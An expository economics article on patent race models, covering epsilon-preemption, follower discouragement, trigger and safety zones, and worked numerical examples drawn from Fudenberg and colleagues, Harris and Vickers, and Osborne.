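# Epsilon-preemption and follower discouragement in multi-stage patent races

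## What a patent race model contains

A patent race is a contest in which two or more firms spend money on research, each trying to make the same discovery first. The winner gets a patent or some other reward that the others miss. Economists began to model such contests as games around 1980. They first asked how many firms in an industry would enter, how hard each would work, and whether society would end up with too much research or too little. Another question was what happens when one firm is ahead. In some models, a firm with any lead, however small, makes its rival give up at once. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) named this result epsilon-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Whether the result holds depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

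### The parts

Most models are winner-take-all, meaning the first firm to succeed receives a prize of value V and the others receive nothing. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, also allowed for a smaller payoff to firms that imitate the winner and found that raising this payoff makes every firm work more slowly.

A firm cannot recover its research spending, whether it wins, loses or quits. When it decides whether to continue, it therefore ignores past spending and weighs only future costs against its chance of winning the prize. Past spending may still leave the firm with knowledge, and a model's results depend a good deal on whether that knowledge affects the firm's chance of winning.

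The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a firm makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If the prize is worth V and research costs c per year, a firm with hazard rate μ gains μV − c per year on average while the race lasts. With a prize of $100 million and costs of $8 million a year, the firm loses $3 million a year in expectation at a hazard rate of 5% a year and gains $4 million at 12%. In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the hazard rate rises with experience, so research works like an investment in which a firm loses money early to improve its odds later.

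The leader is the firm with less expected time left to discovery if both spend at the same rate. The other firm is the follower, though it can still win by luck. Preemption also requires that a firm racing alone can expect a profit, but that both can expect a loss if both stay to the end. Economists call this a natural monopoly. If each firm could expect a profit from staying in regardless of what its rival did, no lead would make the follower quit.

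A patent race model must also specify how the firms choose their strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This requirement is too weak here because it allows a firm to get its way with a threat that it would never carry out. Economists therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best replies from every position the race could reach, including those it never does reach. They usually find one by backward induction, working out what the firms would do at the end of the race and then what they would do earlier, given that they can foresee the end.

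### A race with two rounds

Suppose the prize is worth $100 million. The first round is groundwork, which costs $15 million and cannot produce the discovery. The second round costs $40 million and may produce it. Firm A began earlier than firm B, so A's attempt would succeed 70% of the time and B's 60%. If both attempt it, A gets the patent 50% of the time, B gets it 38% of the time, and both fail 12% of the time. Before each round, each firm either pays for that round or quits for good.

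| Expected profit, $ million | Rival has quit | Rival stays to the end |
|---|---|---|
| A, last round only | +30 | +10 |
| B, last round only | +20 | −2 |
| A, whole race | +15 | −5 |
| B, whole race | +5 | −17 |

Over the whole race, either firm would profit alone, but both lose if both stay. The outcome can be found by working backward from the last round. In that round A makes money whatever B does, so A pays. B can see this, expects to lose $2 million against an active rival, and quits. In the first round, B would therefore be paying $15 million to reach a point at which it is going to quit, so it quits immediately. A carries on alone and expects to make $15 million.

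B would have won the patent 38% of the time, and it might try to use that chance by announcing that it will pay in both rounds whatever happens. If A believed this, it would expect to lose $5 million by staying, so it would leave, and B would make $5 million racing alone. Those two strategies form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because if A stayed anyway, B would rather quit in the last round than lose another $2 million. Fudenberg and colleagues require subgame perfection because without it, followers can preempt leaders as easily as leaders can preempt followers.

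The example falls short of epsilon-preemption because A needs more than a tiny lead. If the two chances of success were 66% and 64%, both firms would find the last round worth paying for. Each would then want the other to leave in the first round, and backward induction would not determine which one did. In the 1983 model, even a tiny lead is enough because time runs continuously, so the leader reaches its break-even point before the follower reaches its own.

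### Models in which nobody can be ahead

The early models leave no room for an argument of this kind. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm makes one payment at the outset, and the payment buys a random completion date. The date follows an exponential distribution: if the payment buys a hazard rate x, the chance of finishing by time t is 1 − e^(−xt). The firm with the earliest date wins. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, writes firm i's expected payoff as

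x_i V / (r + X) − c(x_i),

where X is the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, r is the discount rate and c(x_i) is the cost of the hazard rate that firm i has chosen. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the way firms pay. In their version the research cost runs on until somebody succeeds, and the payoff becomes (x_i V − c(x_i)) / (r + X), less any fixed cost of entry. The change matters for the questions these economists were asking. As more firms enter, each does less research in Loury's model and works at a faster rate in Lee and Wilde's, although Vickers warns that the comparison sets a lump sum against a flow.

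Neither version allows a firm to hold a lead, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Suppose z units of knowledge are too few for the discovery with probability e^(−z), and a firm has already gathered u units without success. The probability that z more will also be too few is e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z), which does not depend on u. A laboratory with ten years of failed work therefore has the same prospects as a new one if both spend the same from now on. Doraszelski (2003) writes in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that "there is no value to knowledge" in such a model.

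Reinganum's papers of 1981 and 1982 gave firms much richer strategies, but the difficulty remained. A firm in her model can vary its effort over time and in response to how much every firm has learned, but in equilibrium its effort depends only on the date. Reinganum traces this to the memoryless distribution and says the result will not hold for other distributions. Effort in her model also rises over time, but Vickers shows that this happens because the model discounts costs but not the prize and fixes a final date. When he discounts both in the same way and moves the final date ever further into the future, effort becomes constant and the solution matches that of Lee and Wilde's simpler model. Effort is constant because, if nobody has succeeded by next year, next year's race is identical to this year's.

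Vickers adds that position is also irrelevant in these models because the firms' luck is independent. If both firms were instead searching for the same unknown amount of knowledge, the one that had gathered less could not succeed until it caught up, because its rival had already covered that ground and found nothing. When luck is completely shared in this way, the race behaves much like one without chance, which is the starting point for the other early group of models.

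### Races as auctions

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) in one of their models, removed uncertainty and treated the race as bidding. The firm that commits most to research innovates first, so the highest bid wins. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's version every firm pays its bid whether or not it wins, and Vickers explains why no set of definite bids is then stable. A firm that expects to be outbid would rather bid nothing, and a firm whose rivals all bid nothing would rather lower its bid. Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoided this problem by letting an established firm commit first. It then bids the full value of the prize, and the others stay out.

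Gilbert and Newbery asked whether a monopolist would keep its market by patenting the technology an entrant needs. Suppose the monopoly is worth $100 million and two competing firms would earn $30 million each. The entrant will bid up to $30 million for the patent. The monopolist would lose $70 million if the entrant got in, so it outbids the entrant and wins at a price of about $30 million. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on an unstated assumption that firms cannot sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, he argued, entrants that are better at research always win.

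In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the advantage belongs to the firm that values the patent more, whereas in epsilon-preemption it belongs to the firm with a head start. In both cases, even a slight advantage decides the whole contest. The auction models are limited, though, because each firm bids only once and neither can respond to the other as the race unfolds. Vickers also found that the price the monopolist pays can depend on an arbitrary choice of who bids first. In a version where losers also forfeit their bids, a challenger that has to move first expects to be outbid and offers nothing, so the monopolist gets the patent for almost nothing.

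By 1982 the literature contained models in which firms compete hard until the discovery, regardless of what has happened earlier in the race, and models in which the slightest advantage ends the competition before it starts. Fudenberg and colleagues regarded both as extreme cases and looked for intermediate ones, in which firms compete hard when nearly level and the follower drops out when the gap is large enough. They tied the difference to leapfrogging, in which the follower overtakes the leader and becomes the favourite. A follower that makes the discovery first by luck, while still behind in experience, has not leapfrogged. On their account, a follower with no hope of becoming the favourite drops out, even if it has a good chance of winning from behind.

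### What can happen to a follower

Quitting, trying less hard and losing more often are different things. Under epsilon-preemption, the follower quits and spends nothing more, so the leader can finish at whatever pace suits it. A follower that stays in with less effort still puts some pressure on the leader. Vickers models this case with a contest closer to a tug-of-war than a patent race, in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Once one firm has a lead, effort falls sharply and that firm very probably wins, but both firms keep making some effort until the end. A follower's cutting back, whether or not it quits, is usually called the discouragement effect.

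A follower can lose more often than the leader without being discouraged. In the one-period game in Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), the leader and the follower make the same effort because the leader is defending exactly what the follower is trying to take, but the follower is still in a worse position. Win and loss counts are therefore weak evidence of whether followers have given up, and a better test is how much they spent. Rasmusen's model cannot produce quitting in any case, since he assumes that the first bit of effort is so productive that nobody ever stops entirely.

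Two more terms describe which firm invests more. Under increasing dominance the leader does, so the gap tends to grow, while under action-reaction the follower does, so the gap tends to close. Rasmusen credits the terms to a 1986 paper by Vickers, who had already used them in his thesis in a slightly different sense, to describe whether the firm that is ahead in one patent race also wins the next. Doraszelski complains that authors use the terms in different ways and settles on the comparison of investment, which is the sense used here. Neither pattern guarantees a result, because a follower that invests more may never catch up and a leader that invests more may still lose through bad luck.

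The proof of epsilon-preemption that Fudenberg and colleagues gave in 1983 requires that the leader can make sure of remaining the favourite for as long as the race lasts, and that the race is too costly for two firms. Discovery in the model they use for the proof is random, and the follower could win on any given day. Another model in the same paper has no randomness in its technology, yet a follower one step behind may keep competing because each firm sees the other's effort a period late. Summaries of this literature tend to say that epsilon-preemption needs deterministic progress, stages that the rivals can observe, and no jumps from behind. Doraszelski, for instance, classes the 1983 paper among deterministic races and writes that the result weakens once chance governs the passage from stage to stage. The list of conditions in these summaries is roughly right as a guide to which models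 give which answer, but it misstates the role of chance.

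## How a small head start drives the follower out

The 1983 proof of epsilon-preemption uses a simple model of research. Two firms have the same technology, and each is either in the race or out of it. A firm in the race spends c per unit of time and cannot pay more to go faster, so its experience, written ω, is just the time it has spent on research. Its hazard rate μ(ω) rises with experience and depends on nothing else, so current spending does not affect the current chance of discovery. Firm one enters at time 0 and firm two at a later date t₂, which the model takes as given. Both then gain experience at the same speed, so firm one has the higher hazard rate for as long as it stays in the race.

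### The profit integral and the two inequalities

As long as nobody has made the discovery, firm i expects to gain μ_i(t)V − c per unit of time at date t. The chance that the race is still on at that date is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [μ₁(s) + μ₂(s)] ds).

With a discount rate r, a firm that enters at t_i and stays until somebody succeeds has an expected profit of

Π_i = ∫ e^(−rt) S(t) [μ_i(t)V − c] dt,

where the integral runs from t_i to infinity. The rival appears in this formula only through S(t). It does not raise the firm's costs or slow its research, but it makes an early end to the race more likely. That hurts because the firm loses money while it is inexperienced and makes money once its hazard rate is high, so an early end mostly cuts off the profitable part.

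Fudenberg and colleagues then make two assumptions about profits. If M(t) stands for ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds, they are

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − M(t)) [μ(t)V − c] dt > 0,

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − 2M(t)) [μ(t)V − c] dt < 0.

The upper line is the profit of a firm that races alone from the start, and the lower line is the profit of each of two firms that start together and never quit. They differ only in the 2, which appears because either of two firms might end the race. When both inequalities hold, the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. By Proposition 1, there is then exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which firm one does research until it makes the discovery and firm two drops out at once. This is true for any head start t₂ greater than zero.

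### An example with numbers

Suppose the prize is 10, research costs each firm 6 per unit of time, and there is no discounting. Each firm must first do groundwork, during which it cannot make the discovery. Its hazard rate is zero until it has one unit of experience and 2 from then on.

A firm on its own pays 6 for the groundwork. After that it gains 2 × 10 − 6 = 14 per unit of time. With a hazard rate of 2, the race lasts another half unit on average, so this phase is worth 7 and the firm's expected profit is 1. Two tied firms also pay 6 each for the groundwork, but their combined hazard rate is 4, so the second phase lasts only a quarter of a unit on average. It is worth 3.5 to each firm, which leaves each with an expected loss of 2.5.

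If one firm has a head start of 0.1, it finishes its groundwork 0.1 before the other and has an 18% chance (1 − e^(−0.2)) of making the discovery in that interval. If it fails, the two firms then have equal chances of winning. The leader therefore wins 59% of the time and the follower 41%, and these chances are worth 5.9 and 4.1. If both stay to the end, each expects to spend 7.2 from the moment the follower enters, so the leader expects to lose 1.3 and the follower 3.1. These figures exclude the 0.6 that the leader has already spent, which is a sunk cost.

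As the groundwork proceeds, there is less left to pay for, and both firms' prospects improve.

| Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Leader's expected profit if both stay | Follower's expected profit if both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| 0.31 | 0.21 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.61 | 0.51 | +1.8 | 0 |

The leader's expected payoff is always 1.8 higher than the follower's. Both firms pay the same costs for the same length of time, so this gap equals the prize multiplied by the difference in their chances of winning. The leader breaks even when its experience reaches 0.31, but the follower breaks even only when the leader's experience reaches 0.61.

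Suppose both firms are still in the race when the leader reaches 0.31. The leader will not quit from then on, because it at least breaks even if the follower stays and does better if the follower quits. The follower would lose 1.8 by staying against a rival that will not quit, so it quits. The leader will not quit before 0.31 either. It needs to spend only 1.3 more to get there from 0.10, and the leader's position is worth 2.9 once the follower has quit, so it will spend the 1.3 even if the follower stays in until then. The follower can foresee this and quits immediately.

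A much smaller lead has the same effect. With a head start of 0.001, which is less than nine hours if the unit of time is a year, the leader wins 50.1% of the time and the follower 49.9%. Both expect to lose about 2.5 if they stay to the end. The leader breaks even when its experience reaches 0.4155, and the follower breaks even when the leader's experience reaches 0.4188. When the leader breaks even, the follower expects to lose only 0.02 by staying, but it still prefers to quit, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. With no head start, both firms break even at 0.417, and the argument does not determine which should leave.

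### The general proof

Fudenberg and colleagues explain the general case with a diagram that has one firm's experience on each axis. They define Ω(ω) as the experience at which a firm just breaks even against a rival with experience ω if both stay to the end. In the example, a firm needs 0.21 against a rival that is only starting, 0.42 against an equal, and 0.61 against a rival that has finished its groundwork. The diagram shows this break-even curve for each firm. While both firms do research, each gains one unit of experience per unit of time, so their joint position moves along a line of slope one. The line starts on the leader's axis, at a distance from the origin equal to the head start, so it crosses the leader's break-even curve before the follower's.

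The last step is easy in the example because neither firm can make the discovery during the groundwork. In the general model, the follower may succeed before the leader breaks even, so the leader cannot count on reaching that point. The paper's appendix handles this problem with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the leader might quit at some dates if both firms were still in, and consider the latest such date. A latest date must exist because a firm with enough experience makes money at every moment and never quits.

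If there is a latest date at which the leader might quit, the leader stays for good after that date. The follower must then either leave or stay to the end, because with a rising hazard rate it never makes sense to spend for a while and leave later. If the follower could at least break even by staying, the leader, which has more experience and a weaker rival, would make a profit by staying and so would not be about to quit. The follower must therefore be certain to leave at that date. A leader about to quit shortly before then could have a profitable race to itself by staying a little longer, so it would not quit. This contradicts the assumption that the leader might quit as late as that date. The leader therefore never quits, and the follower never starts, because it would face a certain rival and an expected loss.

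The proof in the appendix assumes that the hazard rate is a continuous function of experience, but in the example it is not. According to the paper, a somewhat longer proof can avoid this assumption.

The equilibrium also specifies what the firms would do in positions they never reach. A follower quits only if its experience is at or below the break-even curve. If a subsidy or a mistake had kept both firms going until the leader's experience was 0.7 and the follower's 0.6, neither would quit, because most of their costs would be behind them and both could expect to profit from continuing. A race that begins with room for only one firm can therefore have room for two later, when less remains to be spent.

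### What chance does and does not change

The follower in the example drops out even though it would have a 41% chance of winning if it stayed in, or almost an even chance with the smaller head start. Vickers nevertheless groups the 1983 paper with his own early models as work that is tractable only under certainty. That is true of the paper's model with information lags, which he discusses at length, but not of the model behind Proposition 1.

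A small head start drives the follower out only if luck cannot change the order of the two firms while the race continues. Chance affects when a given amount of experience leads to a discovery, but not how fast experience builds up. A lucky follower wins the patent and ends the race, so luck never puts it ahead in a continuing race, where its rival might quit and leave it to race alone. Staying in is therefore worth only the follower's chance of winning from behind multiplied by the prize, which is less than the cost of staying in when the race has room for only one firm. If luck could also move a firm forward without ending the race, as in the paper's two-stage model, the follower could also hope to get ahead and have its rival quit.

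### Which assumptions the proof uses

With the costs and hazard rates of the example, only one firm can race profitably when the prize is between 9 and 15. Below 9, even a single firm would lose money. Above 15, two tied firms both make money, and a lead can drive the follower out only if it is large enough. At a prize of 16, for instance, the follower stays in if its lag is less than about 0.04 and quits if the lag is longer.

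The ranking has to be fixed because the follower quits now only if it knows that it will still be behind when the leader breaks even. If there were a fair chance that the order would be reversed by then, the leader might be the one that has to quit, and the follower might keep investing for that chance. On-or-off effort is the simplest way to rule this out, since a late entrant cannot run an accelerated programme. Fudenberg and colleagues say fixed effort is not essential, provided a leader can see and answer a rival's acceleration without delay.

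Each firm must also know both firms' positions in the race. In this model, it only needs to see when its rival started and whether that rival is still competing. If neither firm knew which had started first, neither could work out which would break even first, and the follower might well continue because it did not know it was the follower.

For the result to hold, each firm must know its rival's costs and how much the rival values the prize, as well as the rival's position. Suppose the head start is again 0.001, but the prize is worth 10.05 to the follower and 10 to the leader. The follower now breaks even first, and by the same reasoning the leader quits. A 0.5% difference in the value of the prize reverses the result, so with a lead this small each firm must know the other's payoffs almost exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the firms are equally efficient, and they concede that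 once efficiency can differ, it is no longer reasonable to suppose that each firm knows its rival's payoffs. They suggest that firms may then compete for a while until the less efficient or less motivated ones drop out, even if no follower can overtake. This limitation seems more serious for very small leads than for large ones. With a head start of 0.1, the prize would have to be worth over 40% more to the follower than to the leader for the follower to break even first.

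The last assumption is that a firm that stops doing research must leave the race for good. Fudenberg and colleagues need this assumption because the race has no final date, though they admit it may look unnecessary, since a firm that pauses can only lose ground. If both firms could stop and restart, they could face the same position repeatedly, and threats of later punishment could then sustain many different arrangements, as in indefinitely repeated games. A version with separate periods and a fixed last one does not need the assumption, because backward induction from the last period rules out such threats.

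Drew Fudenberg has since returned to both kinds of exit in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies AI companies. As in the 1983 model, a firm's technology is the time it has spent in the race, stopping is final, and the rival sees it at once. The payoffs are different, because a firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, while a firm that continues risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Backward induction then gives a different outcome. Beyond a certain level of technology, a firm left alone in the race would stop immediately, so either firm can end the race by stopping, and neither goes past that level.

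*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume whenever they like. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, the model has one equilibrium in which both firms always race and another in which they hold back. The threat of a future race can also keep firms to a slower pace in the present. To exclude threats of this general kind, the 1983 paper assumed that exit is final. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of that assumption, though, because in the 2026 model development also costs nothing and the firms share an interest in avoiding the disaster.

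### How a commitment could drive out the leader

The proof also assumes that a firm cannot commit in advance to staying in the race. In the two-round race, B's announcement that it would stay to the end was an empty threat. If a follower could make that commitment, it could drive out the leader.

Suppose that the follower in the example, on entering with a lag of 0.1, posts a bond of 4 that it forfeits if it quits before the discovery. If both firms stay to the end, the follower expects to lose 3.1, which is less than the bond, so it will stay even if the leader does. The leader knows this and expects to lose 1.3 against a rival that will never leave, so it quits, and the follower goes on alone with an expected profit of 1. The follower never forfeits the bond, but by making its own exit too expensive it has driven out a more experienced firm.

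A follower's commitment can only work if it comes before the leader reaches an experience of 0.31. After that, the leader stays whatever the follower does, and a follower that committed itself would be stuck with a loss. The leader could also post a bond before the follower arrived, which would leave the follower no reason to enter. If both firms committed without knowing what the other had done, both would lose money. When commitments are possible, the advantage therefore goes to the firm that commits first, which need not be the firm that is ahead in research.

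Vickers points out that the auction models build in a commitment of this kind, because a firm's single bid fixes all its spending at the outset. He thinks that a laggard gives up because of what the leader would credibly do later. He compares this with a running race in which effort is painful, and a runner who starts well behind does not try because the one in front would outdo any reasonable effort. In the model behind Proposition 1, the leader only has to continue, without threatening to speed up, and continuing is in its own interest once it has reached its break-even point.

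## Races run in steps, where each side can speed up

In the model behind Proposition 1, a firm can only stay in or leave. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also let both competitors spend more to go faster. They found that the loser still spends nothing, even though it could try to catch up. They also removed chance, so progress depends only on spending, and the prize goes to the first competitor to cover a known distance.

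### The rules and the critical distances

Competitors A and B start at distances X and Y from the finish and take turns. On its turn, a competitor spends as much as it likes, or nothing, and moves further the more it spends. It cannot recover the money. Each sees every earlier move before making its own. The prize is worth V_A to A and V_B to B, and the two may also differ in how heavily they discount the future and in how far a given amount of spending moves them. Vickers mentions an earlier version in which each side had a fixed number of turns. He and Harris dropped it, partly because too much depended on who moved first.

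The solution starts from a list of distances for each competitor, worked out as if it had no rival. A's first critical distance, C₁, is the furthest that A can cover in one move without spending more than the prize is worth. C₂ is the furthest point from which A can get to within C₁ of the finish in one move, complete the race at its own pace, and still not lose money overall. Each later distance is derived from the previous one in the same way, and B has its own list, D₁, D₂ and so on. The gaps between successive distances tend to narrow because a competitor further from the finish has to spend more on the rest of the race, which leaves less of the prize's value to spend on any single move.

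### The proof

Suppose A is within C₁ and B is within D₁, so that either could finish in one move without a loss. Whichever side moves first finishes immediately and wins, because waiting would give the other side the same opportunity. Vickers calls such a region a trigger zone.

If B is instead further back, beyond D₁, and A stays where it is, B cannot finish in one move without a loss. To finish in several moves, B would first have to stop within D₁. It would then be A's turn in the trigger zone, and A would win. B therefore cannot win at a profit and spends nothing, while A goes to the finish at the pace it would choose if it were alone. This region is A's safety zone, and B has a matching one where A is beyond C₁ and B is within D₁.

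These two results determine what happens at positions further out. If A is between C₁ and C₂, B is between D₁ and D₂, and it is A's turn, A can afford to move to within C₁ while B is still beyond D₁, which puts A in its safety zone. A does so at once, since B would otherwise make the corresponding move. This region is therefore another trigger zone. If B is instead beyond D₂, B quits, because it can no longer afford to reach its own safety zone in one move, and any shorter move would leave A free to reach A's. The same argument applies to C₃ and D₃, and to each later pair.

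In general, A wins whoever moves first if, for some n,

X ≤ C_n and Y > D_n,

and B wins if both inequalities are reversed. If A is between C_n and C_(n+1) while B is between D_n and D_(n+1), the first mover wins. If both are beyond all their critical distances, the prize is not worth the journey and neither moves. In every case at most one competitor spends anything. The rival's presence can affect the winner's spending only on its first move, when it may have to hurry out of a trigger zone.

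### A race small enough to solve by hand

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a simplified version that he credits to Vijay Krishna. On each turn a competitor can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The prize is worth between 6 and 7 to each competitor. If neither moves on two successive turns, the race ends without a winner. A competitor with no rival would always take single steps, because two steps cost 4 in one turn but only 2 in separate turns.

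The critical distances are the same for both sides:

- From two steps away, a competitor can finish in one move for 4. It cannot take three steps in a turn, so C₁ is 2.
- From four steps away, it can take two steps for 4 and then two single steps for 2. The total of 6 is just within the value of the prize, so C₂ is 4.
- From six steps away, getting to four in one move would bring the total to 8, which is too much. From five it needs only a single step, for a total of 5, so C₃ is 5.
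- From six steps away, it can take a single step to five, for a total of 6, so C₄ is 6.
- From seven steps away, even single steps cost more than the prize is worth, so the list ends.

The grid below shows who wins from each starting position. "First" means whichever competitor moves first.

| B's steps left | A has 1 left | A has 2 left | A has 3 left | A has 4 left | A has 5 left | A has 6 left |
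|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | First | First | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | First | First | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | First | First | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | First | B |
| 6 | A | A | A | A | A | First |

Osborne fills in the grid from the finish outwards. When both sides have one or two steps left, the side whose turn it is finishes. If it has two left, it must take both at once, because after a single step its rival would finish first. When A has at most two steps left and B has three or more, B cannot finish on its next turn, and A can finish as soon as B comes close, so B stays put and A takes single steps.

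When each side has three or four steps left, the mover needs to get to two while its rival is still at three or more. That takes one step from three and two steps from four. If A has three or four steps left and B has five or more, B can get no closer than three on its next turn, and A would then move to two, so B does not start. At five steps each, the mover takes one step, which leaves its rival too far behind. The same happens at six steps each.

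B can sometimes overtake A but loses money by doing so. Suppose that A has five steps left and B has six, with B to move. B could take two steps, which would put it ahead of A and into its own safety zone. Those steps would cost 4 and the remaining four steps another 4, for a total of 8, but the prize is worth less than 7. If B took only one step, the two would be level and A would move next, so A would win. B would lose money either way, so it quits.

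In the grid, a lead of one step decides the race in only some positions. When A has three steps left and B has four, B still wins if it moves first, because it takes two steps and leaves A outside the two-step boundary. If A has two left and B has three, A wins whoever moves first. A lead of two steps always decides the race, because no trigger zone is more than two steps wide.

### What holds the follower back

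When each side has three steps left and A moves first, A wins by taking three single steps and spends 3. If B took a step after A's first, both would have two left, and A would take its last two at once. That would raise A's total spending from 3 to 5, but A would still win and B would have wasted its money. B foresees this and doesn't move, so A never has to speed up.

B would not stay put if A could take only single steps. After A's first step, B could take two, which would leave B with one step to go and A with two. A would take one step, and B would then finish, having spent 5 on a prize worth more than 6. B is therefore deterred by A's ability to speed up in response, and a limit on A's spending can remove that ability.

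The threat is credible even when carrying it out means losing money on the race as a whole. Osborne illustrates this with the race in which each side has four steps left. A moves first and takes two steps at a cost of 4. B should now give up, but suppose it takes two steps by mistake. Finishing costs A another 4, which brings its total to 8 for a prize worth less than 7. A still finishes, because it then loses between 1 and 2 overall, whereas stopping would lose it the 4 it has already spent.

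A larger prize would not keep the follower in this race, because a follower that stays to the end is certain to lose everything it has spent. In the 1983 model a larger prize could do so, because the follower might be lucky. If the prize in Osborne's race were worth 100, competitors would be willing to start from much further away, but a two-step lead would still make the follower quit.

Competition also does little to speed up the winner. If A moves first, it speeds up from only four of the 36 starting positions in the grid, and then only on its first turn. Harris and Vickers therefore suggest that an incumbent monopolist may have little to fear from potential competition in a patent race. This conclusion depends on each side knowing everything about the other. Osborne suggests that if they are unsure of each other's costs, both may be active for a time, as Fudenberg and colleagues also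 thought.

### Shorter turns

Trigger zones exist because a competitor can gain a lot of ground before its rival can respond. Shorter turns reduce that gain. In a related race where both sides move at the same time, Fudenberg and colleagues shorten the periods by halving the steps and their costs together. The same change to Osborne's race would let a competitor move half a step for 0.5 or a whole step for 2 each turn. If the prize is worth 6.2, the critical distances become 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6. The widest trigger zone is then one step across, so a lead of one step always decides the race. Halving the turns again reduces the lead needed to half a step.

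In the race with continuous distances, the zones shrink in this way only if going faster becomes less and less efficient. Let a competitor that spends at rate a for a turn of length δ cover a distance δa^η, where η is between 0 and 1. It will never spend more than V in one turn, so its rate is at most V/δ and it can cover at most

δ(V/δ)^η = δ^(1−η) V^η.

With η = 1/2 and V = 1, an all-out effort covers a distance of 1 in a turn of length 1, but only 0.1 in a turn of length 0.01. As the turn length δ goes to zero, so does this distance, and the trigger zones collapse onto a line. If η were 1, an all-out effort would cover the distance V no matter how short the turn was. A competitor could then sprint to the finish before its rival could respond, and the first mover would keep its advantage.

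Once the zones have collapsed, it almost never matters who moves first. Between two identical competitors the dividing line is X = Y, so any lead makes the rival quit, which is epsilon-preemption. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lists the Harris and Vickers race under that name, alongside the 1983 paper. The label fits when turns are short and the competitors are equal, but in Osborne's grid the outcome can still depend on who moves first when one side is a step ahead. The result also depends on the absence of chance. In Liu's model, a follower that can try a risky way of making progress stays in while the gap is small.

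### When the one behind is really ahead

If the competitors are not identical, the one nearer the finish may be the one that quits. To find the dividing line, first work out what the race is worth to a competitor with no rival. Call this value Q(X), and suppose that both sides discount at the same rate r. Spending at rate a brings the finish closer at speed a^η, so Q satisfies

rQ = max over a of [−a − Q′(X) a^η],

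where Q′ is negative because a longer journey is worth less. The best rate of spending satisfies −Q′ = a^(1−η)/η. Substituting this back gives a = rηQ/(1−η), which means that a lone competitor speeds up as it nears the finish. Putting this rate into the condition for Q′ gives

Q(X)^η = V^η − KX, with K = (rη/(1−η))^(1−η).

On a short turn, A can afford to spend about Q_A to reach its next safety zone, so each trigger zone is about δ^(1−η) Q_A^η wide on A's side. On B's side it is about δ^(1−η) Q_B^η. The slope of the dividing line is the ratio of the two:

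dY/dX = (V_B^η − KY) / (V_A^η − KX).

The line starts at X = Y = 0, and the solution is

Y/X = (V_B/V_A)^η.

A wins if Y/X is above this value and B wins if it is below, provided that the winner would find the race worth running alone. Suppose η is 1/2 and the prize is worth four times as much to A as to B. The threshold is then 1/2, so A wins if it has less than twice as far to go as B. If B has 10 units to go and A has 19, B quits immediately, even though it is much closer to the finish, because it knows A would be willing to spend enough to get past it if it tried to hold its position.

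Efficiency has a stronger effect than the value of the prize. If A covers twice as much ground as B for the same spending, the outcome is the same as if they were equally efficient and all of A's distances were halved. With equal prizes, A therefore wins from up to twice as far away as B, whatever the value of η. When η is 1/2, being twice as efficient has the same effect as valuing the prize four times as highly.

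Patience matters mainly in long races. Vickers notes that a competitor's first critical distance does not depend on its discount rate, since it collects the prize as soon as it moves, while the later ones grow as it becomes more patient. If the discount rates differ, the dividing line is curved. Suppose that both value the prize at 1, that η is 1/2, and that A discounts at 4% a year and B at 9%. Solving the slope equation with a separate K for each side shows how far away A can be and still win:

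| B's distance | Greatest distance from which A wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 2.29 |
| 3.0 | 3.92 |

Vickers expects all these differences to favour an established firm over a new one. The established firm may already have a sales network, which a new firm would have to pay for out of its winnings, so the patent is worth more to the established firm. It may also have more research experience and cheaper access to finance. In that case the new firm would not enter the race.

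An established firm gains a further advantage if its only aim is to stop the newcomer from winning. Vickers calls this an asymmetrical race. Suppose in Osborne's race B has no use for the prize but loses between 6 and 7 if A gets it. B only has to respond when A moves, rather than pay for every step to the finish, and each time it is willing to spend 4 to avoid the larger loss. B's critical distances are therefore 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, while A's are still 2, 4, 5 and 6.

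If A and B each have six steps left and A moves first, A wins an ordinary race. In the asymmetrical race, if A took one step, B would take two, and B could keep blocking A this way. A could get out of B's reach by taking two steps at once, but its total cost would then be 8. So A never starts, B spends nothing and nobody wins the prize. Vickers finds that in the general version this can happen even if B is further from the finish, is less efficient and has less at stake than A.

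## What changes when the leader sees the follower's effort late

In the models of Harris and Vickers and of Osborne, the leader sees each of its rival's moves before choosing its own, so a follower cannot gain ground unnoticed. The last model in Fudenberg and colleagues' 1983 paper removes this advantage. Progress again depends on effort alone, but the two firms choose their effort simultaneously in each period and learn each other's choice only when the period ends. A follower can therefore exert high effort in a period when the leader has chosen low effort to save money.

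### The rules and the result

In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step at a cost of c₁, or take two steps at a cost of c₂. As in Osborne's race, two steps at once cost more than two single steps, so a firm with no rival never takes two at once. The first firm to complete a given number of steps makes the discovery and wins a patent worth V. If both firms finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has taken more steps in total, and if they are tied, each has an even chance. In the example below, V = 20, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3.

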